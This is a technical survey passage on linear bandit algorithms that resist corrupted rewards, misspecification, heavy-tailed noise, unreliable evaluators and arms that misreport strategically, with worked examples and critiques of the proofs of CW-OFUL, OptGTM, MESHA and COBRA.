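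In the second problem the neglected arm is the best one, worth 3/8. Whenever the algorithm tries it, the attacker records 1/8 instead, which adds 1/4 to the total falsehood. The algorithm receives exactly the same data as in the first problem, so with probability at least 1/2 it tries the arm just as rarely and loses at least 1/8 in almost every round. The total falsehood is at most about 4R_T/(d − 1).

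With d = 10, a million rounds and R_T = d√T = 10,000, a total corruption of about 4,400 is enough to cause regret above 120,000. An algorithm that explores more can tolerate more corruption, but its R_T on honest data is higher. CW-OFUL controls this tradeoff through C̄, its guess of the total corruption. With C̄ = R_T/d, it tolerates as much corruption as any algorithm with the same regret on honest data, up to constants and logarithms.

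An earlier method by Zhao and colleagues needs no guess of C because it runs about log₂(2T) estimators side by side. Each round uses the level-ℓ estimator with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the higher levels receive only a small share of the false reports. The regret is of order C²d√T, which stays below T only while C is below about T^(1/4). For a million rounds that limit is 32, compared with 1,000 for the method of He and colleagues. Ding and colleagues claimed a better rate for unknown C, but Zhao and colleagues argue that one step of that proof doesn't hold.

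### Attackers who must commit first

In the impossibility proof, only the lies the attacker actually tells count toward the limit. Let C_∞ instead be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest lie the attacker prepared for any arm before the algorithm chose. If the algorithm chooses partly at random, hiding one good arm soon makes C_∞ large.

COBE, a method from the model selection paper by Wei and colleagues mentioned earlier, takes advantage of this. It takes an algorithm built for a known corruption level, runs it under several guesses of that level, and drops the guesses that do badly. The best base algorithm Wei and colleagues offered gave regret of order d^4.5·√T + d⁴C_∞, and it had to search a confidence set formed by intersecting exponentially many others. With CW-OFUL as its base, as He and colleagues point out, COBE would reach regret of order d√T + dC_∞ without knowing C_∞.

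When the set of arms is finite and never changes, the phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues is another way to limit the effect of any single lie. In each stage, it plays a G-optimal design, which makes every arm's norm small by the end of the stage, and then discards the arms that are clearly behind. If each stage has on the order of C² rounds, the lies can shift the estimates only by a small constant. Those long stages add a C² term to the regret, and the method has to play the same arms repeatedly, which a news site with a changing pool can't do.

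Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, improved this scheme considerably with a small change. Earlier versions fix how many times to play each arm in a stage, while theirs draws the arm at random from the design in every round. With a known limit on the corruption, its regret is of order d√T + √d·C_∞, and the same algorithm with a different setting achieves d√T + dC. Both orders are the best possible.

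The factor of √d arises because the attacker doesn't know which arms will be drawn. Suppose a stage lasts m rounds and the design draws arm a with probability p(a), and let G = Σ p(a)aaᵀ. Misreporting one reward from arm a by c shifts the estimated reward of arm x by c·xᵀG⁻¹a/m. In a G-optimal design, ‖x‖_{G⁻¹} is at most √d for every arm, so xᵀG⁻¹a can be as large as d. An attacker who sees the draw can misreport only the arms for which it is that large. An attacker who commits beforehand is limited to the average of |xᵀG⁻¹a| over the draw, which is at most ‖x‖_{G⁻¹} ≤ √d.

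Deterministic algorithms lack this advantage because their choices are predictable. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm, including CW-OFUL, has regret of order dC_∞ on some instance. With 100 features, the lost advantage is a factor of ten.

### A model that is slightly wrong in every round

A linear model that is wrong by at most ε in each round amounts to a corruption level of at most C = εT. CW-OFUL run with that value has regret of order d√T + dεT. He et al. compare this with the best achievable order, d√T + √d·εT, and leave open whether one algorithm could be near-optimal for both corruption and misspecification.

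The extra factor of √d in CW-OFUL's bound can make it vacuous. With 100 features, ε = 0.01 and rewards of size 1, dεT equals T, while the better bound's √dεT is only 0.1T, a loss of 0.1 per round up to constants.

Widening the confidence radius directly works better than weighting for this kind of error. The analysis of false rewards also bounded the bias by √(Σ c_s²), which is at most ε√t here. Adding ε√T to the radius and multiplying by the sum of the norms gives a regret term of √d·εT, which is the optimal order. Against a single lie of size C, however, widening again adds C√(dT) to the regret. For a fixed total error, the sum of squares is small when the errors are spread evenly and large when they are concentrated, so weighting is better suited to concentrated errors.

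For a fixed set of arms, Liu and colleagues' randomised elimination has a regret term of √d·C_∞, which is of optimal order both for misspecification and for attackers who commit to their corruption before seeing the arm drawn. The bound covers misspecification because the errors are fixed before the arm is drawn and are at most ε per round, so C_∞ is at most εT.

Liu and colleagues also treat models whose errors are small for good arms and larger for bad ones. If each arm's deviation is at most ρ times its gap to the best arm, then the corruption level C of a run is at most ρ times its regret. When ρ is well below 1/d, the corruption term in a regret bound of order d√T + dC is therefore at most a fraction of the regret. Moving that term to the other side of the inequality leaves a bound of order d√T, with no linear term. Liu and colleagues apply this kind of reduction to any corruption-robust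 algorithm, and they also give a specialised algorithm that tolerates the best possible ρ.

### Heavy tails, correlated arms and budgets

Noise in finance or user behaviour can produce extreme values far more often than the sub-Gaussian condition allows. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) extends these repairs to such noise, assuming only that the average of |η_t|^p is bounded for some p with 1 < p ≤ 2. Its algorithm replaces squared error with the Huber loss, which grows like a square for small errors and only linearly for large ones, so no single reward can pull the estimate very far. It also divides each error by a scale that grows with C and with the norm of the chosen arm. Where corruption determines the scale, the resulting weight is proportional to √d/(C‖x_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}), which is CW-OFUL's weight up to constants and logarithms.

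The regret is of order d·T^(1/p) + d·T^(1/p − 1/2)·max(1, C). With finite variance (p = 2), this is d√T + dC again. With p = 1.4 and 5,000 rounds, each unit of corruption adds about six times as much to the bound as it does with finite variance. The algorithm needs upper limits on C and on the noise, and its computation per round doesn't grow over time.

In a test with ten features, an attacker reversed the sign of the average reward until the changes added up to 100. With finite-variance noise, the algorithm had about the same regret as a 2025 method by Yu and colleagues and ran several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite-variance Pareto noise, the regret of Yu's method grew almost in proportion to T even without an attack, while the new algorithm's regret grew more slowly than T. The test had only 5,000 rounds and ten runs per setting.

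Phased elimination also needs a fixed set of arms. *Contexts can be Cheap* reduced the problem to one with fixed arms when the arms are drawn independently each round. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, extend the reduction to arms that depend on those of the previous round, such as the sensors near a moving vehicle. For each candidate parameter, they compute the average feature vector that a greedy player would choose, and they use these averages as the arms of a fixed-arm algorithm. They delay that algorithm's feedback long enough for the current arms to become nearly independent of the older data. Against an attacker who commits first, the regret is of order d√T + d^1.5·C_∞ with C_∞ unknown, provided the dependence fades fast enough. The bound by Wei and colleagues holds for arbitrary arms, but its corruption term is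 d⁴C_∞. With ten features, C_∞ is multiplied by about 32 in the first bound and by 10,000 in the second.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, study choices that use up a budget, where the records of both reward and resource use may be false. For example, an advertisement falsely recorded as cheap keeps running and uses up the budget. Their main experiment had 20,000 rounds, three actions, 20 features and two resources. In up to 1,000 rounds where one particular action was the best, the attacker lowered its recorded reward by 0.2 and raised its recorded use of both resources by 0.1. They gave the robust algorithm a valid limit on the corruption and measured regret as a share of the best achievable reward.

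| Algorithm | Regret, no corruption and no allowance | Regret, highest corruption | Increase over the same algorithm on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.76% | 1.33% | 1.15 points |
| Robust for rewards only | 0.76% | 1.38% | 1.11 points |
| Not robust | 0.76% | 2.01% | 1.25 points |

The robust algorithms' advantage is smaller in the last column, which compares each one with a clean run that had the same allowance for corruption. The wider bounds lowered regret even without an attack, so only about 0.10 of the 0.68 points between the robust and the non-robust algorithm come from a smaller response to the false data. In a separate test where the attacker falsified only the consumption records, regret increased slightly less for the non-robust algorithm than for the other two. On this instance, the experiment is stronger evidence for wider bounds than for robustness.

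Wang and colleagues tested a method for unknown corruption levels that compares several guesses of the level on one shared history. Over 80,000 rounds, its regret rose by 1.31 points at the highest corruption, compared with 2.57 for the non-robust algorithm. They don't claim lower regret overall, because comparing the guesses itself adds regret.

### When most sources are hostile

All these guarantees weaken as C approaches T. Some feedback is false in a fixed share of rounds for as long as the system runs. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) prove in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* that no method of combining such feedback is reliable. In their model, several evaluators, who may be people or AI models, score each chosen arm. An evaluator may be honest about arithmetic and biased about politics, so dishonest evaluators can be a majority in some contexts even if every evaluator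 is mostly truthful.

The proof compares two worlds that must produce the same feedback. The printed version keeps the dishonest evaluators' reports the same in both worlds and changes only the honest evaluators' reports, so the feedback differs and the argument fails. The argument works if the honest group differs between the worlds.

Suppose there are ten evaluators and two arms. In some contexts, evaluators 1 and 2 report averages of 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, evaluators 3 and 4 report the reverse, and the other six always report 1. In world A the first pair is honest and arm 1 is better, while in world B the second pair is honest and arm 2 is better. The records are identical in both worlds, and eight of the ten evaluators are wrong in each.

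An algorithm that chooses arm 1 with probability q loses 0.2(1 − q) per round in world A and 0.2q in world B. The two losses average 0.1, so in at least one world the algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds with these contexts. In general, if the gap is Δ and these contexts make up a share μ of rounds, the worst-case regret is at least ΔμT/2. Ghasemi and Crowley state a bound half as large. A median, a trimmed mean or a more sophisticated estimator can't help, since each gives the same answer in both worlds. The construction needs two separate groups, either of which could be the honest one, so it fails if more than half of the evaluators are honest in every context.

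Only information from outside the evaluators can tell the worlds apart. Ghasemi and Crowley propose auditing a random share p of rounds, in which the algorithm learns from a trustworthy source whether the chosen arm was good. Their algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses the audited rounds to learn in which contexts each evaluator is reliable. In all rounds, it weights each score by the evaluator's predicted reliability before using the score in the ridge estimate. They recommend being cautious about trusting evaluators, because ignoring an honest one only slows learning, while trusting a liar biases the estimate.

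The stated regret bound is of order √(T·D/p) + d√T + ε_tol·T, where D (the VC dimension) measures how complicated the boundary between an evaluator's honest and dishonest contexts may be, and ε_tol is the bias tolerated in a trusted evaluator. The proof has a gap. It counts the rounds in which a liar goes undetected as lost, but the false scores from those rounds stay in the estimate, and the bound for later rounds leaves them out. These scores add corruption of order √(T·D/p), a level at which unprotected ridge regression can fail.

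The simulation is more encouraging. It had 20 features, five arms and ten evaluators. Two evaluators were honest, three told the truth in half of the contexts and reversed the rewards in the other half, and five gave every arm a score near 1. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100, while plain LinUCB's kept growing in proportion to T, and LinUCB with the median score did even worse. Auditing about 5% of rounds was enough for the algorithm to learn which evaluators to trust, but auditing less than 1% was not. The evaluators' behaviour was synthetic and fixed throughout, and nobody tampered with the audits.

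## What can be done when arms gain by misreporting?

A limit on total misreporting does not protect against arms that misreport in every round, because the total then grows in proportion to T. The alternative is to make misreporting unprofitable, which Kleine Buening and colleagues study as a game. The learner announces its algorithm in advance. In each round, every arm sees its true feature vector and reports any vector of length at most 1. Each arm tries to be chosen as often as possible over the T rounds. Rewards still depend on the true vectors. The researchers study the algorithm's regret when the arms' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

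### Why LinUCB fails in every equilibrium

LinUCB chooses the arm with the highest score, so an arm that reports the highest-scoring vector available at least ties for first place. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium all arms report this vector in every round. The scores then tie and LinUCB chooses at random, so its regret grows in proportion to T on any instance where the regret of random choice does.

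Their proof compares strategies one round at a time. But a report also changes later estimates, and other arms may react to it, so it helps to count the rounds that remain. From any point on, an arm that always reports the highest-scoring vector gets at least 1/K of the remaining rounds on average, regardless of how its earlier reports changed the estimates. In equilibrium, every arm must therefore expect at least 1/K of the remaining rounds. The K arms share these rounds, so each expects exactly 1/K of them. This holds both before and after round t, so each arm has a 1/K chance of being selected in round t.

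The argument assumes that arms can work out the current scores. It also applies to a greedy learner that knows θ* and to the algorithm that Ding and colleagues designed for false features.

In the one-feature example, where arm A is worth 0.5 and arm B is worth 0.4, both arms report 1 in equilibrium, and LinUCB's regret after 10,000 rounds is 500. This is half its regret when only B exaggerates, because A wins back half of the rounds by exaggerating too.

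### The threat of expulsion

Sellers on a platform come back every round, so the learner can threaten to stop choosing them. This works well if the learner knows θ* and the rewards have no noise. For this case, Kleine Buening and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses the arm with the highest described reward and permanently expels any arm whose reward differs from its description. In the last K + 1 rounds, it chooses at random among the remaining arms. An arm that lies gains at most one extra choice before it is expelled, but it loses its share of the last rounds, which is at least (K + 1)/K choices on average. Honesty is therefore a best reply to anything the other arms do, and the regret is at most K + 1 in every equilibrium.

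When the data are noisy, a single lie can't be reliably detected. They conjecture that no algorithm can then have low regret and also make honesty exactly optimal for the arms, so they try to keep the gains from lying small.

Suppose the learner still knows θ*. After n choices of an arm, it expels the arm if

Σ θ*ᵀx_s > Σ r_s + 2R√(n log T), summed over the rounds s in which it chose the arm.

The left side is the total reward expected from the arm's reports, and the last term allows for noise. An honest arm stays in for the whole run with probability at least 1 − 1/T². Noise can hide at most 2R√(n log T) of overstatement beyond this allowance, so an arm that misreports can overstate its rewards by at most 4R√(n log T) in total before it is expelled.

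To take a round from a better arm, a misreporting arm must overstate its reward by at least the gap between them. With a gap of 0.1, R = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, an arm that is never the best can therefore be chosen at most 147 times. An arm that is the best in half of the rounds can take about 900 rounds beyond those, because its allowance for overstatement grows with every round in which it is chosen, including those where it reports honestly. This is why the possible gain is of order √T.

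### OptGTM

When θ* is unknown, the learner has to judge reports using an estimate that false reports may have distorted. The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM), also by Kleine Buening and colleagues, keeps a separate ridge estimate and design matrix for each arm, built only from that arm's reports and rewards, instead of learning θ*. Each round has two steps.

1. Among the arms that remain, choose the one with the highest upper confidence bound, computed from the arm's own estimate.
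2. Expel the chosen arm for good if Σ LCB_s(x_s) > Σ r_s + 2R√(n log T), where LCB_s is the lower confidence bound that the arm's estimate gave in round s.

If OptGTM has expelled every arm, it receives no reward for the rest of the run. Because it keeps a separate estimate for each arm, an arm cannot get a rival expelled by corrupting shared data, and a group of arms cannot steer a common estimate.

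An arm's ellipsoid may exclude θ* when its reports are false, but the central argument does not need θ* to be inside. While an arm remains, its summed lower bounds are at most its total reward plus 2R√(n log T), and that reward is at most its true expected total plus another 2R√(n log T). Each score is two bonuses above the lower bound, so

Σ (score − true average reward) ≤ 2 Σ bonuses + 4R√(n log T).

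The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the bonuses at order d√n, ignoring logarithms. OptGTM therefore limits how much an arm can inflate its scores in total by misreporting, even though the reported vectors may be arbitrarily far from the true ones.

### Why the test uses past estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that even large and repeated lies may go unnoticed if the learner judges all of an arm's reports with the latest estimate. That estimate uses the most data, but least squares fits it to the same rewards that the test compares it with.

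The test can fail completely, as a case with one feature shows. Suppose an arm's mean reward is 0.4 in every round and rewards have no noise. With λ = 1, the latest estimate predicts a total reward of 0.4(Σx_s)²/(1 + Σx_s²) from the arm's n reports x_s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is less than the actual total, 0.4n, whatever the arm reported.

Past estimates can reveal misreporting because each prediction is made before its reward is observed. Suppose the arm honestly reports 0.4 for its first 5,000 choices and then switches to 0.8. After the honest reports, the estimate of θ* is close to 1, so it predicts about 0.8 for the first false report, but the arm earns only about 0.4. With R = 0.1, S = 1, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, OptGTM expels the arm after about 920 false reports. By then, the latest estimate would predict a total of about 2,150, which is below the 2,370 that the arm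 has earned, so a test using only that estimate would not expel it.

### What OptGTM guarantees

If every arm is honest, OptGTM's regret is of order d√(KT), ignoring logarithms. An arm that lies while the others stay honest is chosen at most order d√(KT) more times than if it were honest, so honesty is an approximate Nash equilibrium. OptGTM's regret guarantee is larger than OFUL's by a factor of √K because OptGTM does not share data between arms.

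Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the regret in every exact Nash equilibrium, by order dK²√(KT). The factor K² comes from rounds in which the best arm has been expelled. An honest arm loses at most order d√(KT) of the rounds in which it is best, so in equilibrium every arm must do at least that well. Any one arm can therefore gain at most about K times that amount, which limits how many of its best rounds it can forfeit through expulsion. Summing these forfeited rounds over all K arms gives the second factor of K. The researchers believe the true dependence on K is only √K.

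Both theorems treat the gap between the best arm and the others as a constant in every round. They also assume that arms do not under-report, meaning that an arm's score is never below its true average reward. The arm from the earlier example that always reports 1/2, although its feature alternates between 0 and 1, breaks this second assumption but still passes OptGTM's test because its average reward matches its reports. If the learner knew the variance of the noise in advance, it could also expel arms whose rewards vary too much. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest this but do not analyse it.

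Their simulation had five arms with five features each, and customers with random features of their own. An arm could misreport its own features but not the customer's. After each epoch of 10,000 rounds, every arm adjusted its report using an approximate gradient step, so as to be chosen more often. They ran 20 epochs and averaged the results over ten runs.

LinUCB had less regret than OptGTM in the first epoch, when all arms were honest. LinUCB's regret then rose from epoch to epoch, and by the last it was almost as high as that of random choice. OptGTM's regret stayed about the same throughout, although the arms still misreported their features.

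This evidence comes from sellers who experiment gradually and may not reach equilibrium, so it doesn't establish what happens in equilibrium. With d = K = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the equilibrium bound on regret is about 28,000 even without its constants and logarithms, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 10,000.

### Finding the best arm: MESHA

Li and Zhong consider a learner that must name the best arm after T trials. Their example is a platform that can hold T interviews with candidates who exaggerate their profiles. Here each arm tries to maximise its chance of being named.

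They argue that OptGTM's guarantee depends on an unrealistic condition in Lemma E.1. The condition is that some parameter θ_i explains all of arm i's reports, so that θ_iᵀx_s equals the arm's true average reward in every round. If so, they write, every arm passes the test automatically and the threat has no effect.

The lemma contains this condition, but the proofs of OptGTM's two theorems apply it only to honest arms, for which θ_i = θ*. For arms that misreport, the proofs use the inequality above, which requires only that the arm has not been expelled and that the noise is not extreme. Li and Zhong also say their starvation example violates the condition, but its two inferior arms satisfy it exactly, with θ_i = (0,0.5,0.5). The assumption about under-reporting is more open to criticism.

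Their own algorithm, MESHA, divides the trials into ⌈log₂K⌉ epochs and does the following in each.

1. Try every remaining arm equally often, whatever it reports.
2. Fit a separate estimate to each arm's data from this epoch, and expel the arm if its summed lower bounds exceed an upper bound on its total reward.
3. Keep the better half of the arms, ranked by the average reward that the estimates predict for their reports.

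Uniform sampling prevents starvation, in which the reported vectors lead a G-optimal design to give the best arm no trials. Adding an expulsion test to a design-based algorithm doesn't solve this, because the inferior arms' reports agree with their rewards and the best arm has no rewards to compare with its report. Under MESHA, the best arm in the starvation example gets its share of trials. If every reward equals its mean, that arm ranks first once each arm has had 21 trials.

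The expulsion test contributes much less. MESHA computes the estimate at the end of an epoch and applies it to all the reports of that epoch, which OptGTM avoids doing. An arm's true features never change in this setting, so its average reward m is constant. With noise-free rewards, the predicted total is m·1ᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ1, where the rows of X are the arm's reports and 1 is a vector of ones. The matrix X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ has no eigenvalue above 1, as in the analysis of false rewards. If m is positive, the predicted total cannot exceed the actual total, so the test cannot expel the arm, whatever it reports. The same inequality protects MESHA, because misreporting cannot raise an arm's predicted average above what it earns, apart from noise.

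In any Nash equilibrium, Li and Zhong prove, the chance of naming an arm that is worse than the best by ζ or more falls exponentially in Tζ²/(Kd²), up to logarithms. The theorem requires ζ to be at least

12d√(K log₂K)·log(1 + T)/√T.

With eight arms and three features, this lower limit on ζ falls to 1 only after nearly eight million trials.

The experiments used far fewer trials. With eight arms and three features, MESHA's failure rate fell from 18.8% with 60 trials to 5.6% with 800, across 5,000 repetitions. As the number of trials grew, the design-based algorithm failed almost every time, with or without an expulsion test, though it almost never failed when given the true features. OptGTM sometimes did about as well as MESHA when there were many trials, but with 64 arms and 1,500 trials, MESHA's failure rate was about 11 percentage points lower.

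MESHA also beat Sequential Halving, which ignores features and ranks arms by their plain averages. Li and Zhong attribute this to the information in the features. But MESHA fits each arm to its own rewards alone, so it cannot use the features to learn about one arm from another. For an arm that always reports the same x, the predicted average is the plain average multiplied by n‖x‖²/(1 + n‖x‖²), where n is its number of trials in the epoch. With 60 trials and eight arms, n is 2 in the first epoch. The factor is then 2/3 for a report of length 1 but only 1/3 for a report of length 0.5. With so few trials per arm, the ranking may depend more on the lengths of the reports than on the quality of the arms.

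### COBRA: testing an arm against the others

If an arm lies consistently, the lie cannot be detected from its own data alone. COBRA, an algorithm by Verma and colleagues, therefore tests each arm against data from the other arms. This resembles Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, in which a bidder's payment depends on the others' bids so that the bidder cannot influence its own benchmark, although COBRA uses no payments.

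Like LinUCB, COBRA estimates θ* from the pooled data of all arms. For each arm a, it also computes θ̂_{t,−a} and V_{t,−a} from only the rounds in which it chose other arms. It uses these to compute a lower bound for each of a's reports, and expels a if the sum of these bounds exceeds an upper bound on a's total reward. The test can use the latest estimate because the fit excludes a's own rewards.

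COBRA also checks the arm it is about to choose. If the arm's upper bound is higher when computed from all the data than when computed without that arm's data, COBRA rejects the arm for this round and checks the one with the next-highest score.

Verma and colleagues prove that if all reports are true, then with probability at least 1 − δ COBRA expels no arms and its regret is of order d√T. The bound has no factor of √K because the arms' data are pooled. But the proof treats COBRA as LinUCB plus a test that honest arms pass. It leaves out the rounds in which the other check rejects the best arm, which can happen when that arm's few rewards were lucky and a rival has supplied nearly all the data. The lucky rewards then raise the arm's upper bound, because they increase its estimated reward by more than they shrink the margin added for uncertainty.

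COBRA's guarantee against misreporting depends on how well the other arms' data cover the misreporting arm's direction. Let C_cov be the largest factor by which the confidence width of any vector can grow in any round when COBRA leaves out one arm's data. The regret is of order C_cov·d√T + √(KT) if arms may over-report but never under-report, and if every arm's upper bound is at least as high as the reward implied by its report.

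Both conditions are hard to meet. C_cov can be large even if everyone is honest, because a good algorithm gets most of its data from the best arm. In the two-arm case, LinUCB chooses arm 2 about 9,850 times in 10,000 rounds. No other arm provides information about arm 2's direction, so C_cov is about 99, and the bound is then as large as T. The bound is more useful when features vary and different arms are best in different rounds.

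The condition on the upper bounds fails once an arm that keeps misreporting has pulled the estimate down far enough. Verma and colleagues show that the condition holds if the total over-reporting stays below a known limit, which is again a corruption budget, and the radius is widened by that amount.

An arm that misreports can also get an honest arm expelled. In the earlier example, arm 1 reports (1,0) instead of (0.6,0), which raises the estimate for arm 2, an honest arm that reports (0,1). After 1,000 tries each of arm 1 and the third arm, their data predict that arm 2 earns about 0.86, with a lower bound of about 0.77. Arm 2 actually earns 0.6, so COBRA expels it after a handful of tries. Verma and colleagues' result that honesty is an approximate equilibrium therefore excludes lies that cause such expulsions. These lies don't affect OptGTM's test of arm 2, because it uses only data from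 arm 2.

The main experiments by Verma and colleagues used 1,000 contexts, five arms and ten features, with 20 repetitions. When all arms were honest, COBRA did about as well as LinUCB and better than OptGTM. When one arm exaggerated, COBRA had the lowest regret of all the algorithms, and its regret rose with the size of the exaggeration. The researchers drew the features of all arms at random from the same range, so honest arms supplied data in every direction the exaggerating arm could use, which is the best case for a test that relies on other arms.

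### Both algorithms on the one-feature example

The example with θ* = 1 has the opposite property, because the lie can keep the algorithm from getting any data from the other arm. The table gives the regret after 10,000 rounds if every reward equals its mean. All three algorithms use R = 0.1, λ = S = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Reports (A is worth 0.5, B 0.4) | LinUCB | OptGTM | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, B 0.4 (honest) | 0 | 7 | 1 |
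| A 0.5, B 0.8 | 1,000 | 12 | 1,000 |
| A 1, B 1 | 500 | 13 | 995 |

Under OptGTM, B's report of 0.8 passes the test. B's own estimate settles at half the true weight, as LinUCB's did, so it predicts exactly what B earns. The misreport does little harm because A has its own estimate, which tends to 1. B is chosen about 123 times instead of 74, because the penalty shrinks the estimated reward of a longer vector less. OptGTM protects the learner here by acting like an ordinary bandit algorithm that averages each arm's rewards separately. The 7 in the first row comes from not sharing data between arms.

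COBRA chooses B every round, as LinUCB does. It never gets data from A, so the estimate that leaves out B's data stays at zero. That estimate's lower bound for B is negative, so the test never expels B. If COBRA had begun with 100 honest tries of A, it would have expelled B after six choices.

In the last row, the equilibrium that defeats LinUCB, COBRA does worse than random choice. After about 50 tries of each arm, A's own rewards raise its upper bound above what B's data alone would give, so COBRA's check rejects A and COBRA always chooses B from then on. The test cannot expel B, because its lower bound for B is about 0.3 after 50 tries of A. Neither this row nor the one above contradicts the conditional guarantee, since B's upper bound falls below the reward that B's report implies.

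### People who report only once

The threat of expulsion does not deter people who take part only once, such as a patient who joins a clinical trial, describes their symptoms and receives one treatment. The patient also has a different motive, which is to get the treatment that looks best for them now, and does not care how often the learner chooses a particular arm.

This conflicts with exploration. In the earlier worked example, LinUCB chose arm 2 although arm 1 had the higher estimate. A patient who knew the estimates would prefer arm 1, and would have reason to describe their symptoms differently if that led the algorithm to choose it.

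Hu and Duan (2025) study this kind of problem in *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts*. According to Verma and colleagues, the model is Bayesian, each person interacts with the learner only once, and a linear program produces a mechanism that gives people no reason to lie.

Because the learner can choose arms at random, it can use a linear program to make honesty optimal. The program sets the probability of each arm for every description a person might give. Honesty is optimal if no other description would give the person a higher expected reward, and these conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities. The learner can then find the probabilities closest to the ones it would like to use, subject to these inequalities.

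Suppose there are two kinds of patient, and the current estimates favour arm 1 for both. If patients reported truthfully, the learner would give arm 1 to the first kind with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.5, because it has more to learn about how arm 2 works for the second kind. Patients of the second kind would then claim to be of the first to get arm 1 more often. To prevent this, the learner must use the same probability for both, such as 0.7. It can still explore, but it cannot explore more on the patients from whom it would learn most. If the estimates favoured different arms for the two kinds, the learner could treat them differently, as long as each kind got its preferred arm at least as often as it would by lying.
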